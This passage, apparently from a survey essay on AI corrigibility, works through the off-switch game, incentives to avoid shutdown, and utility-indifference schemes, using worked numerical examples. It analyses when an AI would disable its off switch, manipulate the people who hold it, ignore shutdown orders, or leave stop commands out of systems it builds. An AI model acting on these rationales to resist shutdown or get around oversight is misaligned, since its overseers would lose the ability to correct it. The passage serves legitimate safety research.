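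Every goal that favours shutdown has a counterpart that favours carrying on, formed by swapping the values the goal gives to shutdown and a recurrent state. But some goals that favour carrying on have no counterpart that favours shutdown. For example, if a goal gives 5 for shutdown and 4 for the recurrent state, carrying on earns 12. Swapping the two values raises this to 15, so the agent carries on either way. With n suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown has n different counterparts, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour carrying on. When n is ten, this is at least about 91 per cent.

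A recurrent state is suitable only if the discounted visits to it add up to more than one. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach a state where it can then stay. If each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, the visits add up to 3.9 and the state is suitable. At 80 per cent they add up to only 0.7, so the state is not suitable. Again, a more patient agent has more reasons to avoid shutdown.

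Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for research on how likely they are to hold. They assume that the agent learns a goal and that no state has a negative reward. If every state had a reward of −1, the agent would do best to shut down, and swapping rewards between states would change nothing. The most questionable assumption is that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training.

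Thorstad rejects that assumption because it implies that an agent's training has no effect on what it does in new situations. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake. They have never been in this situation, but they leave the snake alone because they have learned that stealing is wrong. Current AI models also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and reliably refuse when asked to steal things that never came up in their training. An agent that has learned to honour people's requests may likewise honour a request to shut down in new circumstances.

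The CoinRun agent shows that training can teach the wrong general lesson, but it was a simple agent trained on a narrow range of levels. A model trained on a vast range of text may do better. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann give a different reason for doubt in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). A system that already had misaligned goals might behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Training would then reward the good behaviour without changing the goals behind it, and the system could act differently once it recognised that training was over. This argument assumes that the system has already acquired such goals. Thorstad accepts that developers might make agents safer by giving them much more practice with shutdown requests.

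### When a test comes too late

Some safety plans rely on testing a system for dangerous capabilities and shutting it down if it has them. Conitzer points out that by the time a test reveals the danger, the system may already be able to prevent the shutdown. Suppose a laboratory tests its most capable agent every six months, and the agent is equally likely to gain the ability to disable its off switch at any time between tests. On average, it would have that ability for three months before the laboratory found out. More frequent tests would shorten this period, but the laboratory would have to detect a weaker ability that always appears first to avoid it altogether.

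Conitzer also doubts that people would always judge such a system correctly, or give up its benefits once they were enjoying them. He suggests making shutdown the system's main goal.

The timing matters only if the agent has both the ability and a reason to resist. If it has no reason to, the holders can still act on the results of a late test. They can also put the switch further out of the agent's reach. OpenAI's central off switch does this to some extent, because an agent would have to interfere with the central system or the people who run it, which is harder than ignoring a command.

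### From an incentive to a probability

Thornley's theorem shows that any agent that meets the six conditions and prefers to keep running will interfere with its off switch when it loses nothing by doing so. The theorem does not estimate how many agents would interfere. Krakovna and Kramar calculate the proportion of reward functions for which an agent would avoid shutdown. This proportion equals the chance that a trained agent avoids shutdown only if training is equally likely to produce each reward function.

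Suppose that each goal that favours shutdown has exactly ten counterparts that favour carrying on, and that training is w times as likely to produce the shutdown goal as any one of its counterparts. The chance that the agent avoids shutdown is then 10/(10 + w).

| How many times as likely training makes the goal that favours shutdown (w) | Chance that the agent avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
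| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 90 | 10% |
| 990 | 1% |

Thorstad's argument about the snake implies that w is well above 1, but neither he nor Krakovna and Kramar estimate it. In the earlier example, where the holders had a 20 per cent suspicion, waiting was worthwhile only if the chance of losing the switch to an unsound system was below one third. If every agent that tried to avoid shutdown succeeded, w would have to be above 20 for waiting to be worthwhile. Whether w is that high depends on how developers trained the particular system, so it cannot be established by a theorem about incentives.

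## Does uncertainty about human wishes give an AI a reason to keep its off switch?

The off-switch game expresses mathematically Thorstad's point that a request to stop is evidence of a problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an agent whose only goal is to give a person what she wants, but it is unsure what that is. If she decides to switch it off, it can infer that it was about to do something she did not want. The agent may therefore have a reason to leave its off switch alone even though nobody has programmed it to obey.

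### The robot's three choices

The game has two players, a person and a robot, which can stand for any AI system. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the person is U. She knows U but cannot write down her preferences precisely, so the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot moves first. It can:

- act immediately, by disabling the off switch or getting round the person in some other way, which yields U;
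- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- defer, by proposing the action and waiting. The person then allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose the person chooses rationally, so she allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Deferring then yields U or 0, whichever is larger. If the robot does not defer, it does best to act when E[U] is positive and to switch itself off when E[U] is negative. Its incentive to defer, Δ, is the difference:

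Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the same as the formula for the value of a perfect off switch to its holders. The robot values the switch as much as they do because it has the same goals, so the switch prevents the same losses for both. An agent that counts only filled orders, by contrast, loses from a halt whatever the reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is rational, Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. They compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility.

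Neth illustrates the result with an example of Russell's. Rob, a robot assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob defers to Alice by asking first, there is a 60 per cent chance that she will approve, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding a 40 per cent chance of a booking worth −20 to her on average.

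The result depends on Alice's answer reflecting what she wants. If she switched Rob off at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 5 and Rob would do better to book. Her press would then carry no information, so an agent could at best be indifferent to it. A robot that already knows U also has no incentive to defer, since it gains nothing by deferring to a rational person and loses by deferring to someone who might make a mistake.

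### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. For people who are more reliable than toddlers, they derive a formula that sets the robot's uncertainty against the person's mistakes. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

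Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly that chance rises as U rises. The average of π′(U) measures how responsive she is to what is at stake. C is a correction, where she overrides what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on U. The second is what it would expect to lose if corrections came at random.

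Suppose the person misjudges U by a random amount and allows the action if her estimate is positive. The formula then gives these values of Δ:

| Standard deviation of the person's error | Robot's belief: mean 10, standard deviation 20 | Robot's belief: mean 10, standard deviation 40 | Robot's belief: mean 40, standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.96 | 11.45 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 1.68 | 9.81 | −1.07 |
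| 40 | −0.64 | 6.81 | −5.03 |

The first row repeats the values for a perfect switch. Where Δ is negative, the robot does better by acting without asking. A robot that is confident its action is good, as in the last column, will bypass even a fairly accurate person.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers, whatever probability distribution describes its belief and whatever kind of mistakes the person makes. The five numbers are the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the person's chances of deciding correctly in each case.

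Let G be the probability that the action is good times the average gain, and L the probability that it is bad times the average loss. If the robot would otherwise act, it should defer when

L × (chance that she stops a bad action) > G × (chance that she stops a good one)

In the hotel example, G is 18 and L is 8. If Alice is equally likely to err whether Rob's plan is good or bad, Rob should defer as long as she errs less than 31 per cent of the time.

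Such a robot has a reason to avoid the person only if she sometimes wrongly stops good actions. If she wrongly approves a bad action, the result is the same as if the robot had acted without asking. A person who approves everything therefore gives the robot no reason to avoid her, but its deference doesn't protect her. For example, OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June, so an agent that deferred to them would have continued too.

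A robot with the right beliefs bypasses its holders only when that is good for them on average. In the earlier example of a system that yields either 10 or −300, the holders should ignore their own alarm if the probability of a bad case is below about 0.4 per cent, and the robot would stop deferring to them at the same point. But if the robot puts the probability at 0.1 per cent when it is really 5 per cent, it acts without the holders, and the system is worth −5.5 instead of 5.55.

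### The cost of making a robot less sure

Developers might try to avoid this by making the robot less confident than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a version of the game where each customer gives the robot an imprecise hint about what she wants, and the designer decides how far the robot should trust it. Distrusting the hints made the robot more willing to defer, but customers were best off when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Their loss from a mismatch was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

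A robot that defers still has to choose what to propose. Suppose Alice would value one of ten hotels at 50 and each of the others at −10, and can refuse any proposal for a value of 0. If her hints let Rob propose the right hotel 80 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 40 on average. If Rob ignores the hints and proposes a hotel at random, deferring is worth only 5, so Rob is of little use even though Alice can still refuse a bad hotel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

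### How few mistakes are enough

Neth argues that the off-switch game does not guarantee deference because its assumptions about both players are too strong. Suppose Rob is now more confident, and thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and deferring to a rational Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the incentive to defer is only 0.5. By the condition above, with G at 40.5 and L at 0.5, Rob stops deferring once Alice's answers are wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. If Rob's range were −1 to 99, he would stop at about one wrong answer in 10,000.

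Answers can be wrong for many reasons. Rob may mishear "yes" as "no", or Alice may be lying, bargaining or deceiving herself about what she wants. Developers could program the robot to assume that people never mislead it, but Neth thinks this would make it much worse at tasks that require understanding people, such as the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another.

The example also shows the difference between deferring to Alice and learning from her. If her answers are wrong 2 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 39.68. Rob could instead ask her and then decide for itself. After hearing "no", it would still think there was a 16 per cent chance that she would like the hotel, by an average of 45, and an 84 per cent chance that she would dislike it, by an average of 5. Booking would be worth about 2.8, so Rob would book anyway. Good's theorem still holds, since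 listening to Alice does no harm, but it does not cover deferring, which means giving up the option to overrule her.

One reply is that Rob is right to overrule Alice if her "no" is probably a mistake. Neth accepts this if Rob's initial probabilities are reasonable. However, the off-switch game was attractive because the robot would defer whenever it was wrong, so developers would not need to specify human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the robot's initial probabilities, developers have to get those right instead, which is probably just as hard. Neth applies this to another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot confident enough that people would approve would carry out the plan without asking.

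The 1.2 per cent limit also depends on the kind of mistakes Alice makes. Neth assumes that she is equally likely to err whatever the stakes, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when the stakes are low. Suppose Alice answers at random if the hotel is worth between −5 and 5 to her and is otherwise always right. She then errs 5 per cent of the time, about four times Neth's limit. Deferring is still worth 40.375, so Rob still asks. If that range were wider, Rob would keep asking until her error rate reached 10 per cent. People who hold an off switch can therefore encourage an AI to defer by avoiding mistaken stops when the stakes are high, even if they make many trivial ones.

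Booking a hotel without asking is also much less serious than disabling an off switch. Both are the same move in the game, but a purchasing agent can pay a routine invoice without permission and still leave its managers able to stop it the next day. Neth's example does not show that an agent would sabotage its switch after a few wrong answers. The agent would have a reason to sabotage it if it expected mistaken stops to lose more value over time than correct stops saved.

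### Agents that might refuse information

Neth also doubts that AI agents would maximise expected utility and be certain of revising their probabilities correctly, as Good's theorem requires. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may turn down free evidence because the evidence could mislead it. An agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact figures may also turn it down. Exact revisions are so hard to compute that real systems could at best approximate them. A well-informed agent should therefore allow for mistakes in its own reasoning.

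Developers could choose not to build agents that are averse to risk or to unknown probabilities. Neth replies that many people are averse to both and may want the agents that act for them to share these aversions.

These doubts matter little in the original game, where the person never errs and her answer takes effect automatically. Whatever U turns out to be, deferring is at least as good as acting or switching off, because it yields U if U is positive and 0 otherwise. A cautious agent should therefore be as willing to defer as any other, and it does not have to revise any probabilities to benefit. The doubts matter more when the person may err, or when the agent has to interpret her answer and decide what to do about it. Even then, caution does not always favour bypassing her. If Alice might wrongly approve the hotel, an agent that judged each choice only by its worst outcome would switch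 itself off rather than book or ask. Switching off is harmless for a hotel booking but could be dangerous in a hospital.

### When the robot misunderstands what people want

The robot's beliefs can be wrong in ways that no amount of evidence will correct. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider a robot that receives a series of orders and infers the person's preferences from them. They prove that always obeying is the best policy only if the person always gives the best order. Otherwise, a robot that acts on its estimate of the person's preferences does better on average. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

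As the robot learns more, it comes to obey only the orders that are best. If the person gives worse orders, the robot learns from them more slowly but eventually gains more by disobeying.

All this assumes that the robot's model of what people might want is correct. Suppose a purchasing agent's model of its managers' preferences covers only price and delivery time, but the managers also care how suppliers treat their workers. They tell the agent not to use the supplier that is both cheapest and fastest. No preference about price and delivery time could explain that order, so the agent treats it as a mistake and buys from that supplier anyway.

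Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something people care about obeys less than it should. A robot whose model includes irrelevant considerations obeys more, and still does better than one that always obeys. They therefore recommend giving robots more complex models and making them err on the side of obedience. They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. A robot that assumes whichever preferences make the orders so far most likely should nearly always obey the first order it receives. If it would disobey that order, its model is probably incomplete, and it should become more obedient.

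Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a mistake by the programmers. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework that includes the off-switch game, a robot pursues a person's goal while learning what that goal is. In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers wrote a plus sign instead of a minus in the robot's reward formula, which would make the robot value the −50 outcome at 54.

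With the wrong sign, the risky action looks better to the robot than the safe one in both cases. The robot would therefore take the risky action whichever case the person revealed, so it ignores her orders, including an order to shut down. There is a 5 per cent chance that the sign is wrong and the risky action is also harmful, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. The other 95 per cent of cases can raise it by at most 1.9, so she would do better not to use the robot.

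The robot in this example is uncertain about what the person wants but certain of the formula that contains the mistake. Carey argues that uncertainty could replace a working shutdown button only if developers made the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, and did so without bugs.

If the programmers instead make the robot obey every shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. That yields 1 in 90 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. The protection fails if the faulty robot can find a way to reach its goal without anyone being able to give the shutdown order. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors. The rest of the system must also have no reason to remove the module.

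Carey's example is relevant to when the holders of an off switch should press it, because that depends on the chance of losing the switch if the system is unsound. A company that tested only correctly programmed robots of this kind would find that they obeyed its orders, but the faulty robots, which it most needed to stop, would ignore them.

### What remains once the robot has learned

Soares and colleagues had raised a similar objection in 2015, before the off-switch game. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct any alarming behaviour by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it has reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. If the programmers tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, it would still resist, because their objection is not evidence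 about which drug is more satisfying. The programmers can correct its beliefs about what satisfies people, but not its assumption that satisfaction is the goal.

Even when the goal is right, the robot's incentive to defer fades as it learns, because the person can tell it less that it does not already know. In the table above, a robot with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20 gains 1.68 by deferring to a person whose own error has a standard deviation of 20. If learning from other sources brings the robot's standard deviation below about 15 and its mean stays the same, it does better to act without her. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

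Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes the off switch the robot's only source of information. If the robot has other sources, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. In the first hotel example, if Alice's answers are wrong 5 per cent of the time, deferring to her is worth 16.7. If Rob could study her past trips and learn exactly how much she would like the hotel, deciding for itself would be worth 18.

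This does no harm if Rob has learned what Alice wants. But Rob would behave the same way if it were merely convinced that it had. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that deference requires both an agent whose uncertainty is justified and a person whose interventions reflect her wishes, and that it weakens if either is missing.

### When the robot knows more than the person

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant about the proposed action, but people who can switch off a capable AI system often have much less information than the system. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a person and an assistant who want the same thing but have different information.

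In one of their examples, the person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant does not. The assistant has some code for deleting the files. It knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern type, and the person does not. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code yields 0, and running it yields:

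| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person must decide without knowing the type of code. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it is worth 2, so she agrees. Always deferring is worth 1 overall.

The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields 3 or −1. When the assistant asks, the person can infer that the code is modern, so she agrees if she has version 2.0 and refuses otherwise. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass the person even though she is perfectly rational and they share a goal.

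The best solution is for the assistant to tell her which type of code it has. She can then make the right decision in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is one of the best plans if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. The same is true if the person already knows everything the assistant does, even if neither knows everything that matters.

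Giving the person only some of the missing information can make things worse. In another version of the example, there are three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code:

| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the person can see only the first digit of the version number. The assistant then does best by always deferring to her. She refuses if the digit is 1 and agrees if it is 2, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant ran type A code without asking, the average would fall to 5/6.

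Now suppose she can see the whole version number. The best plan is for the assistant to run type A code without asking and defer only for type B. She then refuses if she has version 1.0 and agrees otherwise, for an average payoff of 4/3. If the assistant always deferred, the average would be 7/6. Better information raises the payoff but makes the assistant defer less often, because she can now make much better use of what a request reveals about the type of code.

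Better but still limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the assistant send one more message changes it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. They also consider a person who infers nothing from the fact that the assistant has asked. Giving such a person more information can lower the payoff, so the assistant may have a reason to keep her less informed.

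The person may have no reason to object, since the assistant bypasses her only when that raises the payoff they share. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. In the file-deletion example, the payoff leaves out any value she places on being asked before a program runs on her computer. Their games also have only one round, assume that asking does not reduce the payoff, and may not resemble common situations, as they acknowledge. The safest lesson for the holders of an off switch is to require full reports, because a system that can tell them everything it has observed has no need to bypass them for their own good.

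### Later versions of the game

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that Wängberg and colleagues model an irrational person as someone who seeks the worst outcome, and that the robot in Wängberg and colleagues' game never learns the person's preferences. In their own version, the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate the person's preferences from a series of her choices. In one example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter, and the robot learns much more from 30 comparisons than from eight. They confirm that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants, and show that she has nothing to gain by lying to it.

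They also point out that comparisons of this kind reveal the order of the person's preferences but not their strength. This makes Neth's objection harder to answer. Whether the robot should defer depends on how much the person would gain from a good action and lose from a bad one. The robot cannot learn those amounts from choices alone, so it has to rely partly on its initial assumptions.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider the burden that communicating places on the person. In the second hotel example, deferring gains Rob only 0.5, so he would stop asking if the burden on Alice of answering were greater than that. An agent that makes thousands of small purchases a day could rarely justify asking about any of them, although its managers would still want to be able to halt it. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the off-switch game to several agents.

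These models assume an agent that calculates expected utilities from explicit probabilities. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to this calculation. *The Oversight Game* (2025) assumes less about the agent. At each step, the agent either acts or asks for oversight, and it learns from rewards to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when it is safe. The original off-switch game is a special case with a single step. The agent's reason to accept oversight comes from the rewards instead of from built-in uncertainty, so the people who can halt it depend on what it learned still being right in situations that never came up in training.

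Two other extensions give the off switch a more explicit role. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to what the person tells the robot about her preferences, so the robot does not have to infer whether she wants it to stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small set of separate utilities and proves that they guarantee corrigibility in an adapted one-round version of the game that Garber and colleagues devised. It counts the switch as functional if the agent ends up off when it waits for the person and she tells it to stop. An agent that values a functional switch for its own sake has a reason to keep it even after learning everything it can about her wishes. Developers would still have to write those utilities correctly, and in Carey's example a single wrong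 sign made the robot ignore an order to shut down.

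## Can an AI be made indifferent to being switched off?

The robot in the off-switch game does not disable its off switch because it expects to gain by leaving it working, but this holds only if the robot's goal and beliefs are roughly right. Utility indifference requires less of the agent. Developers adjust the agent's utility function so that it expects the same utility whether or not somebody switches it off. If that works, it should work even for an agent with a bad goal, the kind the holders most need to stop.

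### A fixed reward for stopping

The simplest version gives the agent a fixed amount of utility for shutting down after a press. Suppose an agent expects 100 from running, and there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will press its off switch. It can lower that chance to 10 per cent by reassuring its managers, or raise it to 90 per cent by alarming them. Either would cost it 5 in later output, which it loses only if it keeps running. Its expected utility is then:

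| Reward for shutting down | Leave the chance at 50% | Lower it to 10% | Raise it to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

With no reward, the agent prevents the button press, and with a reward of 200 it tries to cause one. It leaves its managers alone only in the middle row. Soares and colleagues prove that penalizing interference does not solve the problem, because for any given penalty, the agent will still interfere if the reward is low enough or high enough.

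In the example, any reward between 88.75 and 101.25 is safe. If the agent loses only 1 by influencing the managers, the safe range narrows to 97.75 to 100.25. A more capable agent can probably find ways to influence people and lose less by doing so, so developers would have to set its reward more precisely.

The right reward also changes while the agent runs. Suppose the reward is 100 and the agent wins a contract that raises the value of running to 150. Preventing a press is then worth 140.5 to the agent, while leaving the switch alone is worth 125. If it instead loses a contract and the value of running falls to 60, seeking a press is worth 95.5 and leaving the switch alone is worth 80. Developers who relied on a fixed reward would need to know at every moment how much value the agent expected from running.

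### Compensation that adjusts itself

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed that the agent work out the reward itself. He imagined a person ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of treachery. An AI that minded being blown up would first take control of the explosives or the person. An AI that did not mind would leave both alone, even if it was planning to turn on people, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

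Let X be the event that sets off the halt, and let u be the agent's original utility function. Sort the possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. Within a group, E1 is the set of worlds where X happens and E0 the set where it does not, and U(E1) and U(E0) are their average utilities. Armstrong replaces u with a new function, v:

- in E0, v = u
- in E1, v = u − U(E1) + U(E0)

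The proof that the agent is indifferent takes only a few lines. U(E1) and U(E0) are constants within a group, so the average of v over E1 is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0), which equals U(E0). The average of v over E0 is also U(E0). If X has probability p, the agent therefore expects

p × U(E0) + (1 − p) × U(E0) = U(E0)

whatever p is, and it gains nothing by changing p.

In the example, shutting down is worth 0 to the agent and running is worth 100, so v after a press is 0 − 0 + 100 = 100. If the agent spends 5 on influencing its managers, it enters a group of worlds where running is worth 95, and a press is then worth 95 too. Interfering in either direction lowers its expected value from 100 to 95, so it doesn't interfere. If it wins the large contract, both outcomes rise to 150. Making this adjustment requires access to the agent's utility function but not an understanding of its goal.

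Armstrong recommends that X be something like a quantum measurement, with a fixed probability that the agent cannot improve on. If the agent became certain that X would happen, U(E0) would be an average over impossible worlds, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. A person's decision to press a switch is very different from a quantum measurement, because it depends on what the agent has been doing.

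He also considers an agent that rewrites its own utility function. He expects it to keep the adjustment unless doing so puts it at a disadvantage, which he warns could happen if, for example, somebody threatened to destroy every AI that had been made indifferent.

### What the agent stops caring about

Soares and colleagues adapt the method to a switch that people control. In their model, the agent takes an action a, people press the switch or don't, and the agent then acts once more. It has a normal utility function, UN, and another, US, that rewards shutting down. Without a press it receives UN. After a press it receives US + f(a), where

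f(a) = E[UN given a and no press] − E[US given a and a press]

The first term compensates the agent for the work it will miss, and the second cancels whatever it would gain from shutting down. By the time somebody presses the button, f(a) is fixed, so the agent can do no better than shut down as US requires. Before then, it will not accept even a tiny loss to change the chance that the button is pressed.

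However, the agent's expected utility is now E[UN given a and no press] in both cases. It therefore chooses its first action exactly as a normal agent would if it believed nobody would press the switch, which has some bad effects.

One problem is that the agent has no reason to pass the switch on to the systems it builds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software to control heavy machinery. Suppose making the machines obey a stop command lowers the value of the project from 100 to 99, and machines that ignore the command would cause a loss of 1,000 after a press. If the chance of a press is 50 per cent, the expected loss to people from leaving out the command is 500. The agent leaves it out anyway, because the compensation, f(a), covers the damage after a press, however large it is. Here f(a) is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, so the agent ends up with −1,000 + 1,100 = 100, compared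 with 99 if it had included the command.

The agent may also treat a press of the switch as a way to avoid bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the switch on tails, then no press means the coin landed heads, so the agent expects 10 and builds the arm.

The arm does little damage, but the same reasoning makes terrible gambles attractive. Suppose the agent can earn a safe 100 or take a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of gaining 1,000 and a 99 per cent chance of losing 1,000. If it arranges for the button to be pressed whenever it loses, it values the gamble at 1,000, although its average payoff is −980.

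The incentive is reversed when the agent would be halted after good news. If managers would halt a purchasing agent as soon as it gained control of the company's whole budget, and the agent considers gaining that control very good news, it has a reason to persuade them beforehand not to halt it. So an agent that is indifferent to the shutdown button being pressed may still care a great deal about when it is pressed.

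### Attempts to repair the method

Soares and colleagues suggest that the gambling might be fixed by having the agent consider what its actions cause instead of what it would learn from the button not being pressed. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a website about AI alignment, describes some attempts at this but reports no success.

In one of them, the agent always gives a weight of 25 per cent to its switch being pressed, whatever the real probability. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The agent can commit to pressing its own switch if the asteroid hits. Every impact then happens in a world where the switch is pressed, so the agent acts as if it had reduced the chance of an impact to 25 per cent. It would also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the switch if the ticket lost, and treat its chance of winning as 75 per cent.

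Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed cutting the link between the switch being pressed and the causes of the press when the agent calculates expected utility, so that it would calculate no benefit from tying the switch to the asteroid. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent could give the actual world a probability of almost zero, because it ignores a real connection between the press and other events.

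Soares and colleagues think the problem with the machinery is harder to fix. They had asked for an agent that behaves normally until somebody presses the switch, and a normal agent would not use any resources to maintain a switch it believed nobody would press. Developers who want the switch maintained therefore have to decide how much normal work the agent should give up to maintain it. If they tell the agent to protect the switch above all else, it might use all its resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

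They would also have to define what counts as shutting down. If an agent stops controlling its machinery the moment somebody presses the switch, it may endanger people nearby. If it first has to take down a half-finished building, parts of it must keep running for hours or days.

### A switch worth nothing to the agent

All these difficulties arise because an indifferent agent places no value on the option to halt it. In the first hotel example, Rob gained 8 by letting Alice decide. If Rob were indifferent, he would gain 0, because he would be compensated for any booking she stopped. He would let her stop him, but he would not spend a minute repairing a broken line to her or mention that the hotel was noisy. He would also have no reason to learn from her refusal what kind of hotel she likes.

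Indifference therefore removes only one of the ways in which holders can lose a switch. Suppose the agent's best plan is to move to a faster server, where there is a 20 per cent chance that the off switch does not work. An indifferent agent will move, even though it is not trying to escape. In the earlier example where the holders had a 20 per cent suspicion, waiting was worth 4 − 12h, where h is the chance of losing the switch. The move raises h from 0 to 0.2, which lowers the value of waiting from 4 to 1.6. The holders have to maintain the switch themselves and check that it still works after every change the agent makes.

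Carey tested compensation on the robot that may have a wrong sign in its reward formula. It obeys every shutdown order but can also take a route on which nobody can give one. Carey compared three rewards for shutting down:

- A large fixed reward makes the robot shut down whether or not it has the wrong sign, so it does no harm and no work, and the game is worth 0.
- Compensation equal to what the robot would have earned from that point works if the other route costs the robot slightly more. The game is then worth 0.9.
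- The same compensation fails if the other route pays slightly more. The faulty robot takes that route, and the expected value of the game is negative.

Carey thinks a small gain from avoiding the switch is as realistic as a small loss, because an agent might find another use for the hardware or computing power the switch takes up. This is the machinery problem again, and even a very small gain is enough to cause it.

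Developers could keep the robot exactly indifferent between the two routes, but then nothing determines which it takes. They might tell it to break ties by doing whatever the person prefers. Carey replies that there would be a tie whenever the robot was able to shut down, so the person would have to make all those decisions and the robot would have little independence.

### Three different aims

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) distinguishes three things developers may want from indifference. The agent's reward may need to depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence it. The agent may need to act as if an event will never happen. Or the agent may need to switch from one goal to another without preparing for the change.

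Their example is a robot at a concert. At the door, it gives wristbands to guests it thinks are old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A person checks one guest in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if it has made a mistake. Half the guests are under age, and the robot judges age correctly from appearance two times in three. If it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, it earns about 0.50 per guest. It therefore gives one to everybody, which earns it 0.99 per guest.

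Developers can achieve the first aim by making the reward depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification. The robot cannot change the answer, so it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. This works for the concert but not for an off switch because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, a reward that depends on what would have happened does not let people control the agent by what they do now. They offer another version that does allow this control, based on events that the robot cannot influence, such as the random checks.

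For the second aim, they prove that an agent that gets the same fixed reward whenever an event happens will act as if the event were impossible. For example, an agent that gets a fixed amount when a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't change what it gets. The proof requires that the agent cannot affect the probability of the event, so it does not apply to an agent that can alarm or reassure the people who hold its switch.

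The third aim is the closest to a shutdown. When the goal changes, the agent receives a correction equal to the most reward it could still have expected under the old goal minus the reward it expects under the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, with this correction, the agent does what is best for the old goal before the change and for the new goal afterwards. At the concert, the correction cancels what the robot would have earned from its extra wristbands.

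They assume that the agent has a correct model of the world. They also admit that the correction is unstable, because the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new goal, which should make the agent more likely to keep the correction.

### Agents that do not learn from interruptions

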